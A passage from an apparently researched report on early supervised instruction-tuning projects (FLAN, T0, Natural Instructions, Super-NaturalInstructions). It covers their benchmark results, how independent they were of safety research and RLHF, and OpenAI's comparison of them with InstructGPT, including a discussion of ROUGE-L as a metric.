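| Encoder-decoder | Continuing a passage from its opening | 41.7 | 45.8 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
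| Encoder-decoder | Filling gaps | not tested | 60.6 | not tested | 51.3 |

The model in the first row is the closest to FLAN's design. It has 4.8 billion parameters, fewer than the largest model that FLAN's tuning had harmed, yet it improved on both sets of tests. T0's kind of base model did best after tuning, as T0's developers had supposed, but its advantage came from the combination of architecture and pretraining, since an encoder-decoder that had learned to continue passages did worst. The encoder-decoders were also larger, at 11 billion parameters, though Wang, Roberts and colleagues had matched the designs on computation.

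The choice of baseline could explain part of the disagreement. Google's team gave their untuned model GPT-3's prompts. BigScience gave the untuned T5 the same natural prompts as T0, and a model that starts near chance can't get much worse with tuning. The second set of tests used prompts that suited untuned models, and the decoder still gained 6.2 points. Three of the roughly 30 datasets in these tests were also in the tuning data, but they could account for the whole gain only if each had improved by about 60 points. That is very unlikely, because two of them are yes-or-no tasks on which guessing scores 50.

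Later in 2022, BigScience researchers tuned BLOOM, a family of multilingual decoder-only models. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) found gains on held-out tasks at every size they tried, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and the gains grew with size. This is consistent with the decoder result above, but it is weaker evidence because the untuned BLOOM models were close to guessing on these tests.

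The evidence on prompt variety is less clear. At Google, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on FLAN's original data and, separately, on the full P3 pool. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects on which guessing would score 25%, the model tuned on FLAN's data scored 41.4% zero-shot and the one tuned on P3 scored 46.1%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the FLAN-tuned model scored higher, 28.1 to 26.0. P3 also covers more datasets, so even its lead on MMLU may not be due to the prompts. FLAN's templates were evidently good enough to teach a small T5 something general, and T0 had improved a great deal with one prompt per dataset.

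So T0's data worked on a small decoder, and FLAN's data worked on a small T5. Neither of BigScience's explanations can be complete, although the choice of base model clearly affects the size of the gain. The Google team's suggestion that about 40 tasks had filled the small models' capacity seems even less plausible. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on up to 1,836 tasks, and all but the smallest were still improving on MMLU at the largest number of tasks, including the second smallest, which has about 250 million parameters.

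Training settings may have played a part. T0's recipe used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorization, and Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that every design they tested did worse without it. They also tuned for 13 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as FLAN. None of these studies repeated FLAN's 8-billion-parameter experiment while changing one thing at a time, so it remains unclear why FLAN's smaller models got worse. The studies did show, though, that groups with models of a few billion parameters could use instruction tuning.

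Wang, Roberts and colleagues warn that the tuned encoder-decoders, which did best on these tests, may not suit the open-ended writing that decoder-only models are good at. The tests rewarded choosing the right answer, so a group that wanted an assistant and chose a design by its scores would have picked the one less promising for conversation.

### Super-NaturalInstructions

*Natural Instructions* showed that models did better on new tasks when they were trained on more tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, April 2022) therefore assembled a much larger set of 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages, with about five million instances.

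The 88 contributors had answered a public invitation or were students on a course at Arizona State University. They took tasks from public datasets and from the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects, and invented others, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each submission went through an automatic check for problems such as duplicate instances. One or two other contributors then reviewed it, typically asking for several rounds of changes. Crowdworkers then commented on the English instructions. The schema was simpler than before, with only a definition and positive and negative examples, each example having a short explanation. Definitions averaged 57 words, compared with 25 for the prompts in BigScience's pool and 8 for FLAN's.

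#### Training Tk-Instruct

The group then tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on 757 of the English tasks to make Tk-Instruct. They tested it on 119 other English tasks, from 12 categories kept out of training, and dropped any training task from the same source dataset as a test task. By default, each prompt contained the task definition, two positive examples and then the input, which makes Tk-Instruct a few-shot model in the usual sense, unlike FLAN and T0.

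Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L. The untuned T5 scored 30.2, barely more than the 28.5 from copying the output of a random example in the prompt. A T5 trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, so Tk-Instruct, given instructions and two examples, closed most of the gap between the two T5 models. Crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference in 77% of cases. Tk-Instruct also outscored InstructGPT on this benchmark, although most people don't ask an assistant to do research tasks of this kind.

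T0 scored only 32.3, and Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspected that their style of instruction was too unlike its training prompts. Sutawika and colleagues found the reverse when they tested the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct on prompts written to resemble natural human communication. It did much worse than a model of the same size trained on BigScience's style of prompt, and they blamed its training format, which had fixed fields for "Definition", "Input" and "Output". Each model had learned to follow instructions mainly as its own makers wrote them, which is a limitation if the instructions will come from the public.

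Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter version showed which parts of the instruction mattered. A model trained and tested with only a short label for each task scored 21.2. Replacing the label with the definition raised the score to 45.0, and adding two positive examples raised it to 54.3. Adding negative examples made no difference, and adding the explanations lowered the score to 52.6. The model trained on definitions and examples scored 42.1 when researchers gave it only a definition, as most users would.

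#### What scaling did

With so many tasks, the group could test two ways of adding training data. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by about the same number of points, and the score was still rising at 757 tasks. Using more than 64 instances per task did not improve it further.

That second result means nearly all of the five million instances were unnecessary for teaching a model to handle new requests. Sixty-four instances of each of 757 tasks come to about 48,000, less than four times the number of prompts for which OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations. A group with that goal would have done better to collect more kinds of request than more instances of each.

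Performance also rose log-linearly with model size, from the smallest T5 to the 11-billion-parameter one. Training on more tasks could partly make up for a smaller model. T5-large, with under a billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model after training on 128.

However, a collection with more tasks does not always produce a better model. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 35.6% on MMLU when tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions, lower than when tuned on FLAN's data or P3, each of which covers far fewer datasets. They caution that a model may gain little from more tasks from a single source. The tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions share one format, and many are variations on the same research problems.

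### What these groups lacked

None of the three projects could tune a base model on the scale of GPT-3. Mishra and colleagues could send prompts to GPT-3 but could not change its parameters, and in their first experiments usage limits restricted them to 50 instances per task. The model they could train was about 1,200 times smaller. A year later, Wang, Mishra and colleagues wrote that their computing budget did not allow them to train the larger models that existed. Their scaling results suggest that a larger model would have performed better, because performance was still improving with size at 11 billion parameters.

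BigScience removed this obstacle for itself in 2022 by training the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM and releasing it publicly. In November, the month of ChatGPT's release, it released BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version. Yet BLOOMZ did worse on held-out tasks than the much smaller mT0, a 13-billion-parameter relative of T0 tuned on the same data. Sutawika and colleagues attribute this to mT0's architecture, its pretraining task, and its larger amount of training text, about a trillion tokens compared with BLOOM's 366 billion.

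The open projects also lacked information about what people want from a language model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on its customers' requests but did not publish those requests, and Wang, Mishra and colleagues complained that this made it hard to tell what the supervised data had contributed to the model's success. The open projects had to use datasets that researchers had built for other purposes. Those datasets favour short outputs, as the same group acknowledged of its own collection. BigScience also left out datasets taken from forums and social media, to keep harmful content out of T0's training. That was a reasonable precaution, but it removed some of the text that most resembles how people write to each other.

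Their benchmarks gave them little reason to look for anything else. Longpre and colleagues removed one source of data at a time from a mixture that included FLAN's datasets, P3, Super-NaturalInstructions and some dialogue. The MMLU score fell from 47.3 to 45.7 without FLAN's datasets but only to 47.1 without the dialogue, so a team choosing its data by that score could have left dialogue out.

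## How independent were these projects of safety research?

The supervised projects help show what would have happened without RLHF only if they would have gone ahead without it. A project could have depended on safety research for its people and funding, its ideas, its tools and data, or the models and tests its builders compared it with. These don't matter equally. If safety researchers had given Google the idea for FLAN, there might have been no FLAN without them, but if they had only set a score to beat, Google could have built the same model and compared it with something else.

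A project could also depend on OpenAI without depending on safety research. FLAN, Natural Instructions and T0 all owed something to GPT-3, and several people who worked on GPT-3, including Dario Amodei, Jeffrey Wu and Daniel Ziegler, also worked on RLHF. But GPT-3 was a base model trained without human feedback, so OpenAI could have built it even if nobody had developed RLHF.

### People and funding

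FLAN came out of Google's work on large language models and chatbots. In the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues credit Maarten Bosma with the idea and the first implementation. They thank Daniel De Freitas, who worked on the LaMDA chatbot, for helping to start the project, advising on large models and sharing some of his computing resources. De Freitas had also helped pretrain FLAN's base model. Bosma and Quoc Le, who also worked on FLAN, had recently used the same model in a study of language models writing computer programs. All nine authors worked at Google Research, and they name no outside funder.

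Natural Instructions had academic and government backing. In *Natural-Instructions*, the first version of their paper, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) note that Mishra did the work as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI. In the final version, they list funding from the National Science Foundation, the Paul G. Allen Foundation, and two agencies that fund research for the US military, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research.

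T0's support came from a wider range of sources. BigScience processed its data and ran its evaluations on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and some of the funding came through a French AI institute supported by the national research agency. But the models were trained on Google's processors, using free time that Google had given to Hugging Face, the company at the centre of BigScience. One of the roughly 40 authors was Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective some of whose members were interested in alignment. This connects T0 to people who cared about safety, but only weakly, given the number of authors.

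None of the three teams names a funder devoted to AI safety. By this measure, all three projects were independent of safety research, although T0 can hardly be called independent of Google.

### A separate line of ideas

Language researchers had been moving towards instruction tuning for several years. In June 2018, more than a year before OpenAI first applied human feedback to a language model, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce recast ten language tasks as question answering. The model received a passage and a question about it. For example, the passage might be a sentence with a question asking for its translation, or a review with a question asking whether it was positive or negative. Because the question specified the task, one model could do all ten.

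McCann's group didn't start from a model pretrained on raw text, and, as Wei and colleagues point out, they tested zero-shot transfer only to new kinds of text, not to new kinds of task. Later projects filled these gaps:

- T5 (Google, October 2019) combined pretraining with a format in which every task takes text in and gives text out. A short label at the start of the input named the task.
- UnifiedQA (Allen Institute for AI, May 2020) further trained T5 on question-answering datasets that had previously needed separate models, all put into one format.
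- The Turking Test (October 2020), by Avia Efrat and Omer Levy, asked whether a model could work from instructions like those given to crowdworkers. GPT-2 did badly on every task, including picking out the *n*th word of a sentence, which FLAN would still get wrong a year later.
- CrossFit (April 2021) showed that training on many tasks helped a model learn an unfamiliar one from a few examples.

In *Meta-tuning Language Models to Answer Prompts Better*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that a version of UnifiedQA with 770 million parameters could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 92% accuracy without being given any examples. GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger, had a published accuracy of 80%. They concluded that specializing in answering questions had made the smaller model better at answering prompts.

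Natural Instructions followed directly from the Turking Test, which Mishra and colleagues name as their inspiration. They thought their own models, unlike GPT-2, had benefited from instructions because they had split the crowdworkers' jobs into small tasks and put every instruction into one format.

Several of these projects shared people or methods. Daniel Khashabi, UnifiedQA's first author, also worked on Natural Instructions, as did his UnifiedQA coauthor Hannaneh Hajishirzi. Colin Raffel, T5's first author, was one of T0's four lead authors. FLAN's developers took their rule for balancing large and small datasets from T5, and they thank Adam Roberts, another T5 author, for help with debugging.

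These projects were not separate inventions. The FLAN paper discusses Natural Instructions and Zhong's work, and the T0 paper discusses all three. But several groups were working on closely related ideas, so instruction tuning didn't depend on any one of them. Their papers also give no sign that they got the idea from RLHF. OpenAI had published its RLHF work on summarization in September 2020, yet none of the three teams discusses RLHF in its review of earlier research.

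### The reasons they gave

Wei and colleagues wanted better zero-shot performance because it would open language models to "a broader audience". BigScience developed T0 to answer a more theoretical question. One influential explanation of GPT-3's abilities was that web text contains implicit examples of many tasks, such as lists of trivia questions with answers, so a model that learns to predict the text also learns the tasks. BigScience asked whether deliberately training on many tasks could produce the same generalization in a much smaller model and make it less sensitive to how prompts were worded. Mishra and colleagues returned to John McCarthy's proposal from around 1960 for a machine that would take instructions as knowledge and act on them. They also thought the field needed a harder problem because models were reaching the ceiling on existing benchmarks.

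OpenAI's alignment team gave different reasons. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 had learned to predict web text "rather than to safely perform the language task that the user wants". Its outputs could therefore be false, toxic or otherwise harmful, and OpenAI described such models as not aligned with their users. OpenAI used human preferences because it considered safety and alignment too complex and subjective to measure with simple automatic metrics.

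In the FLAN paper, Wei and colleagues warned that biases in labelled datasets could carry over into a tuned model's answers, and that models requiring less expertise to use could spread risks as well as benefits. They suggested that instruction tuning might also reduce bias, citing work at OpenAI by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison, who had fine-tuned a model on a small, curated set of demonstrations. This is the paper's clearest trace of safety-related research, but it concerns a possible future use of instruction tuning, not the reason for developing it.

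#### Did Zhong's paper have an alignment motive?

BigScience's researchers thank Ruiqi Zhong, a doctoral student at Berkeley, for early discussions about T0. If Zhong's own project had grown out of alignment research, that research would have influenced T0 indirectly.

Zhong and colleagues collected classification datasets from 43 sources and turned each label into one or more yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the review positive?" They wrote 441 questions by hand, trained UnifiedQA on them, and tested it on kinds of classification left out of training. The retrained model did better than the original UnifiedQA on most labels. Their stated aim was more accurate zero-shot classification. They also hoped to measure the knowledge in language models, since test scores might understate it when a model hasn't been trained to answer prompts. In a later version of the paper, they call next-word prediction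 "misaligned" with zero-shot learning, meaning only that it trains the model for a different task.

Zhong's group had some contact with safety research. It thanks Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works partly on AI safety, for comments. It also used three datasets from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which Steinhardt co-wrote. One is for judging whether a person's claim to deserve something is reasonable. But the group treated these as more classification data, alongside datasets for detecting clickbait and irony. There is no sign of an alignment motive, so the conversations with Zhong don't count against T0's independence.

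The paper does show how far people with no such motive had got. Zhong and colleagues believed that most of the model's ability came from pretraining and that tuning mainly adapted it to prompts. OpenAI described InstructGPT similarly, as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had. Zhong and colleagues also noted that their question writers, all computer science students, might not represent real users. They predicted that companies selling access to language models would have an incentive to collect customers' prompts and train on them. OpenAI got many of the prompts for InstructGPT this way.

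### Tools and data

None of the three teams trained on anything from OpenAI. They started with base models from Google and Facebook and built their training data from existing research datasets.

Two of the teams used OpenAI's API to make comparisons. BigScience's researchers tested how sensitive the base version of GPT-3 was to the wording of prompts. Mishra and colleagues, who thank OpenAI for academic access to the API, also tested the base model in the first version of their paper. In the final version, published in 2022, the model they call GPT-3 is "davinci-instruct", which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. Readers could easily mistake that comparison for one between a small tuned model and a large untuned one.

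Without the API, these teams couldn't have made some of their comparisons, but BART and T0 would have been the same because their training didn't use OpenAI's models.

### Yardsticks

The projects depended on OpenAI most for their baseline. In 2021 that was GPT-3, and it influenced both T0's training data and how BigScience tested the model. To make the zero-shot comparison fair, BigScience left every dataset on which OpenAI had evaluated GPT-3 out of the main T0 model's training. It added those datasets only for the variants T0+ and T0++. GPT-3 was still a base model, so comparing against it did not make the projects dependent on RLHF.

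These projects were less clearly independent of safety research from 2022. In its January announcement, OpenAI cited FLAN and T0 as related work and reported that raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs on its customers' prompts. In April the Super-NaturalInstructions team compared its own model, Tk-Instruct, with InstructGPT. Anyone working on instruction tuning after January could see what a model trained with human feedback did well and choose data or tests accordingly. A project from later in 2022 might therefore owe some of its goals to RLHF even if it used only supervised learning.

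### OpenAI's first instruction models

The most serious evidence against full independence is that OpenAI offered instruction-following models long before it announced InstructGPT. The company opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta running GPT-3 models, according to Gilbane's *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface* (2020). In a footnote to the InstructGPT announcement of 27 January 2022, OpenAI says it deployed an earlier version in January 2021. This is consistent with its statement in the main text that the models had been in beta for more than a year. By November 2021, SiliconANGLE (2021) had described this "Instruct series" as one of the most significant additions to the API.

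OpenAI's first instruction models preceded Natural Instructions by about three months, FLAN by eight and T0 by nine. The table lists the events in order, with each paper dated by its first public version.

| Date | OpenAI | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Publishes GPT-3 | UnifiedQA (Allen Institute for AI) |
| June 2020 | Opens its API in private beta | |
| September 2020 | Publishes summarization models trained with RLHF | |
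| October 2020 | | The Turking Test |
| January 2021 | Puts its first instruction-following models on the API | |
| April 2021 | | Natural Instructions, CrossFit and Zhong's meta-tuning paper |
| September 2021 | Publishes a book summarizer trained with human feedback | FLAN (Google) |
| October 2021 | | T0 (BigScience) |
| January 2022 | Announces InstructGPT and makes it the API's default | |
| March 2022 | Publishes the InstructGPT paper | |
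| April 2022 | | Super-NaturalInstructions |
| October 2022 | | Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model with 540 billion parameters (Google) |
| November 2022 | Releases ChatGPT | BLOOMZ (BigScience) |
| December 2022 | | OPT-IML (Meta) |

Google's and BigScience's researchers knew about OpenAI's Instruct series before they published. In the first version of the FLAN paper, Wei and colleagues say that the series' goals looked similar to theirs, judging from examples on OpenAI's website, but that OpenAI had released no research paper about it. BigScience's researchers also mention the series in the first version of the T0 paper, but they did not compare T0 with it because OpenAI had published no details. The first version of Mishra and colleagues' paper doesn't mention it.

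OpenAI's website could have shown these teams that instruction-following models were possible and that a company thought them worth selling, but not how to train one. The FLAN paper doesn't say when Bosma had the idea or what prompted it, so the Instruct series may have contributed. Any influence was probably limited, because OpenAI paid people to write responses to requests, whereas Google's team rewrote research datasets, as earlier language researchers had done.

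The timing makes it less likely that OpenAI's Instruct series influenced Natural Instructions. Preparing the instructions took 5 to 34 hours per task, or 305 to 2,074 hours for all 61 tasks. One person working 40 hours a week would need between eight weeks and a year to do that, and the team also had to run its experiments. The paper appeared at most 15 weeks after OpenAI deployed its models. Several people could have shared the work, so this isn't proof, but the project had probably begun before the Instruct series came out.

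Even if the Instruct series inspired FLAN, FLAN wouldn't be a product of RLHF, because OpenAI tuned those early models on demonstrations alone. Whether the influence matters depends on whether one imagines OpenAI without RLHF or without its alignment team. The team could have released those models without developing RLHF, and Google could still have seen them. But if the team had never existed, OpenAI might have released them later or not at all. The team may also have collected demonstrations partly because they were the first step of its planned RLHF method, which would make the two cases harder to separate.

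### Where the claim of independence holds

Natural Instructions has the strongest claim to independence. Its inspiration, funding and training data all came from outside safety research, and the work probably started before OpenAI had an instruction model to imitate. The case for Zhong's paper is nearly as strong. FLAN and T0 were built without drawing on safety research, but their developers knew what OpenAI was selling, and nobody has shown that this didn't affect when they did the work or how much effort they put into it. Since many groups were already close to the same idea, it would be surprising if this knowledge changed the timing by more than a few months.

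The natural cut-off is 27 January 2022, when OpenAI announced InstructGPT. Supervised projects published after that can still show what supervised training can do, since that doesn't depend on why researchers tried it. They are much weaker evidence of when researchers would have tried it, or what they would have aimed for, if OpenAI had not gone first.

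## Were these models as useful to real users as OpenAI's?

These models were less useful, at least for the requests that OpenAI's customers were making. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the datasets behind FLAN and T0, and the contractors who judged the outputs preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models almost four times out of five. But they also preferred a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned only on demonstrations over the FLAN and T0 models, so a large part of InstructGPT's lead came from its training data rather than from RLHF.

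### OpenAI's test

FLAN and T0 had different base models from InstructGPT, so testing the published models would have mixed up the effects of the base model and the tuning. OpenAI avoided this by tuning its own 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each dataset. FLAN's dataset had about 1.2 million examples. The expanded version of T0's dataset, T0++, had 96 million, so OpenAI sampled about a million of them to keep the amounts similar.

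The sampling probably did little harm, because the Super-NaturalInstructions team found no benefit from using more than 64 instances per task. Longer training probably wouldn't have helped either. The reward model's scores for the FLAN-tuned model's outputs stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, and labelers saw a version trained on 896,000.

The main baseline was a supervised model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations. The test prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data. For each prompt, labelers scored several outputs from 1 to 7 and ranked them. The table gives win rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

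| Version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 | Against the supervised baseline | Against InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | below 50 | 15 ± 3 |
| No tuning, with a well-chosen prompt | below 50 | 29 ± 4 |
| Tuned on T0's data | 26.8 ± 2 | 21 ± 4 |
| Tuned on FLAN's data | 29.8 ± 2 | 22 ± 4 |
| Tuned on demonstrations (the baseline) | 50 | 26.6 ± 2 |
| InstructGPT: demonstrations, then RLHF | 73.4 ± 2 | 50 |

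Fine-tuning GPT-3 on roughly a million examples of research tasks, from either FLAN or T0, helped these customers about as much as a good prompt did. Labelers scored both tuned models higher than plain GPT-3, and about the same as GPT-3 with the best prompt that two researchers found in hour-long searches.

### How much of the gap came from the data?

The models tuned on FLAN's data and on demonstrations both learned by supervised training, so the gap between them is mainly due to the data. InstructGPT then added RLHF. Comparing the gain from the change of data with the gain from RLHF shows how much of the total improvement a supervised project could have achieved by collecting better examples.

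Percentages are awkward for this because they can't exceed 100, so a model that already wins most comparisons has little room to improve. Log-odds don't have this limit. For a win rate *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when two models are evenly matched. In OpenAI's reward model, the difference between two responses' rewards also represents log-odds, in this case that a labeler will prefer one response to the other.

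The baseline beat the FLAN-tuned model in 70.2% of comparisons, and InstructGPT beat the baseline in 73.4%. In log-odds, the two steps are:

$$\text{FLAN's data to demonstrations: } \ln\frac{0.702}{0.298} \approx 0.86$$

$$\text{demonstrations to InstructGPT: } \ln\frac{0.734}{0.266} \approx 1.02$$

By this measure, changing the data mattered nearly as much as adding RLHF. If the comparison starts from T0's data, the effect of changing the data is 1.00, practically equal to that of adding RLHF.

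#### Why the steps don't add up

If log-odds could be added, InstructGPT's lead over the FLAN-tuned model would be 0.86 + 1.02, or about 1.87 using unrounded values. That corresponds to a win rate of 87%, but the measured rate was 78%. For T0, the predicted rate is 88% and the measured rate was 79%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain these gaps. Even with both steps at the bottom of their confidence intervals, the predicted rate for FLAN is 84%, which is above the measured rate's upper confidence limit of 82%.

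Adding log-odds assumes that each model has a single level of quality that applies to every prompt. In practice, some requests are so easy, or so hard, that all three models do about equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that labelers were in effect choosing at random on 40% of the prompts. To produce the published averages, the baseline would have had to beat the FLAN-tuned model on about 84% of the remaining prompts, and InstructGPT would have had to beat the baseline on 89%. Adding the log-odds for those prompts gives InstructGPT a 98% win rate over the FLAN-tuned model. Including the other 40% brings its overall win rate to 79%, close to what OpenAI measured.

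In the table, prompted GPT-3 did at least as well against InstructGPT as the supervised baseline did, even though labelers preferred the baseline to prompted GPT-3. This is another sign that these figures don't fit on one scale.

The two steps are still worth comparing, because OpenAI measured both against the same baseline and neither figure depends on the sum. In the invented example, the steps grow to 1.63 and 2.09, so changing the data still makes about four-fifths as much difference as adding RLHF.

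#### What the RLHF step includes

More seriously, the second step changed the data as well as the method. Of the roughly 12,700 prompts in the supervised training set, labelers had written 11,295 and customers only 1,430. The reward model's training set had 26,584 customer prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,144. InstructGPT was therefore trained on far more requests of the kind used in the labelers' tests than the baseline was.

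Many of the demonstrations were also short. Their median length was 18 tokens, about a sentence, for prompts that labelers had written, and 39 tokens for customers' prompts. Many of the labelers' prompts were repetitive because a labeler would write one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers would make several training items from it, each with a different selection of the examples.

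So OpenAI could have made a better supervised model from GPT-3 than the baseline. Training on demonstrations for 25,000 customer prompts might have closed part of the gap. That would have cost more, because writing a good answer generally takes longer than ranking a few, but it would not have required a reward model or reinforcement learning. The 1.02 figure measures what OpenAI gained from its whole RLHF stage, including the additional customer prompts.

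### What customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons why the research datasets did worse. Researchers tend to build datasets for tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Such datasets also can't easily cover the variety of things real users type.

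The table shows how labelers classified the customers' prompts. OpenAI's researchers made up the examples to resemble real requests. The last column lists the closest material in FLAN's training data.

| Type of request | Share (%) | Example | Closest material in FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6 | Write a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents | Reviews written from a rating, sentences written from structured data |
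| Open question answering | 12.4 | Who built the Statue of Liberty? | Questions answered from memory |
| Brainstorming | 11.2 | List ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career | None |
| Chat | 8.4 | Reply to someone who wants to cancel a subscription | Two conversational question-answering datasets |
| Rewriting | 6.6 | Make a formal text more light-hearted | Translation and paraphrase |
| Summarization | 4.2 | Summarize a text for a second-grade student | Eleven summarization datasets |
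| Classification | 3.5 | Rate how sarcastic a text is | Sentiment and inference |
| Other | 3.5 | Look something up on Google | None |
| Closed question answering | 2.6 | Give the moral of a story in the prompt | Reading comprehension |
| Extraction | 1.9 | List the course titles in a table | Little |

This mismatch is large enough to explain the whole gap between training on FLAN's data and training on the demonstrations. If the two models had been equally good at everything except generation and brainstorming, a win rate of about 15% on those two types would have given the FLAN-tuned model its overall 29.8%. That is plausible for a model whose training answers were mostly labels, short facts and translations. But the published win rates are averages over all types of request, so they don't show whether the FLAN-tuned model matched the other model on classification and questions.

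In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, a university-led group (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022) later found a similar pattern with different prompts and judges. They wrote 252 instructions based on ways people might use a language model, including email, social media, entertainment and programming. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to tune GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from T0's data and, separately, on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The instructions' writers then graded the responses on a four-level scale, from satisfying to irrelevant or invalid. Both models did much worse than text-davinci-001, an InstructGPT model on OpenAI's API.

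This result is especially useful because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-001 with reinforcement learning. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI said that the InstructGPT models on its API used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one it described. It trained text-davinci-001 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had given the top score of 7. Selecting training examples by people's ratings is a simple form of human feedback, so the model didn't learn from demonstrations alone. But the result shows that supervised training on suitable data could produce a model well ahead of those tuned on research datasets.

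### Research tasks gave the opposite ranking

In the Super-NaturalInstructions team's own comparison, the supervised research model, Tk-Instruct, beat InstructGPT. Wang, Mishra and colleagues tested several models on their 119 held-out English tasks, giving each model a definition of the task and two worked examples. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 and InstructGPT 52.1, although InstructGPT had 16 times as many parameters. GPT-3 without tuning scored 45.0.

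#### What ROUGE-L measures

These are ROUGE-L scores. Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed the measure as a way to evaluate summaries without paying people to grade every one. The program looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and a reference answer, ignoring any words in between. If the sequence has *L* words, the reference *m* words and the output *n* words, then recall is *R* = *L*/*m* and precision is *P* = *L*/*n*. When the two count equally, the score is

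$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2RP}{R + P}$$

Researchers usually multiply this by 100. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three of the four words in order, so it scores 75. "The gunman kill police" scores 50, although it reverses who killed whom.

The measure works well when there is one short correct answer. If the reference is "yes", then "yes" scores 100 and "no" scores 0. It works less well when a model answers correctly in its own words. By the formula above, "Yes, it does" scores only 50, because two of its three words are not in the reference. For a story or a list of ideas, an excellent response may share few words with the reference except common ones such as "the" and "and".

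Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, tested ROUGE-L on 20 of the same 119 tasks. They tuned several newer models, and three people rated the correctness of the models' answers. The researchers then checked how often ROUGE-L and the human ratings agreed on which of two answers was better, or that the two were tied. The two methods agreed on 75% of pairs across all the English tasks, but on only 48% for tasks with long answers. The researchers gave title generation as an example of a task where no set of references could cover all the good answers.

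ROUGE-L was still a reasonable choice for ranking models on this benchmark. Half of the 12 test categories call for an exact answer, such as whether one text implies another or which word completes an analogy. Wang, Mishra and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare several models' answers with the references on 60 of the tasks, and the models' average human ratings correlated almost perfectly with their ROUGE-L scores. That supports the ranking on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the measure is reliable for individual answers or open-ended writing.

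#### Why Tk-Instruct won

Tk-Instruct had been trained on other tasks from the same collection as the test tasks. The instructions had the same layout and a similar style, and many of the tasks also called for short answers. InstructGPT had learned mostly from other kinds of request. Wang, Mishra and colleagues point out that its training data could have overlapped with the test tasks, but that would have helped InstructGPT.

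Some of Tk-Instruct's advantage depended on the worked examples. Wang, Kordi and colleagues repeated the test with only the task definitions, again using the text-davinci-001 version of InstructGPT.

| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L, definition only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no tuning | 175 billion | 6.8 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 33.1 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 175 billion | 37.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 175 billion | 40.8 |
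| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 46.0 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 175 billion | 49.5 |

Tk-Instruct's lead fell from 9.9 points to 5.2. The two tests aren't perfectly comparable, because the earlier one tested InstructGPT on only 20 instances per task to save money. But a change this large suggests the examples had helped Tk-Instruct more than InstructGPT.

The table also shows that training on research data was not enough to give a model an advantage on research tasks. GPT-3 tuned on T0's data, which consists of research tasks, scored slightly lower than InstructGPT. Only the models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored higher than InstructGPT. Models did better when they had trained on instructions and tasks much like those in the test, and OpenAI's data was the closest match for its customers' requests.

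The comparison with Tk-Instruct provides little evidence about RLHF, because both models were supervised. Wang, Mishra and colleagues described InstructGPT as a model trained with reinforcement learning, as many people did at the time, but they tested text-davinci-001, which was not. The result mainly reflects the two models' training data.

#### What InstructGPT lost

InstructGPT's training also made it worse at some research tasks. On DROP, which tests reading and simple arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 27.5 without examples and InstructGPT scored 15.2. On translation from French to English, the score fell from 38.9 to 34.3. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax".

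Nearly all of the loss on DROP was present before reinforcement learning, since the supervised baseline, trained only on demonstrations, scored 15.8. Training on demonstrations did less damage to translation, where the baseline still scored 36.9. OpenAI limited the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning stage. Without that text, the translation score fell to 24.2.

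These losses mattered little to OpenAI's customers, who preferred help with writing, but would have mattered more to a research group that judged its progress by benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues thought the most broadly capable model would combine both kinds of data.

### Weaknesses of OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI tested its own model using its own customers' prompts and its own labelers. The customers had typed these prompts into a web interface for earlier InstructGPT models, so the prompts reflected what people already thought those models could do. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, which made them even less typical of the public.

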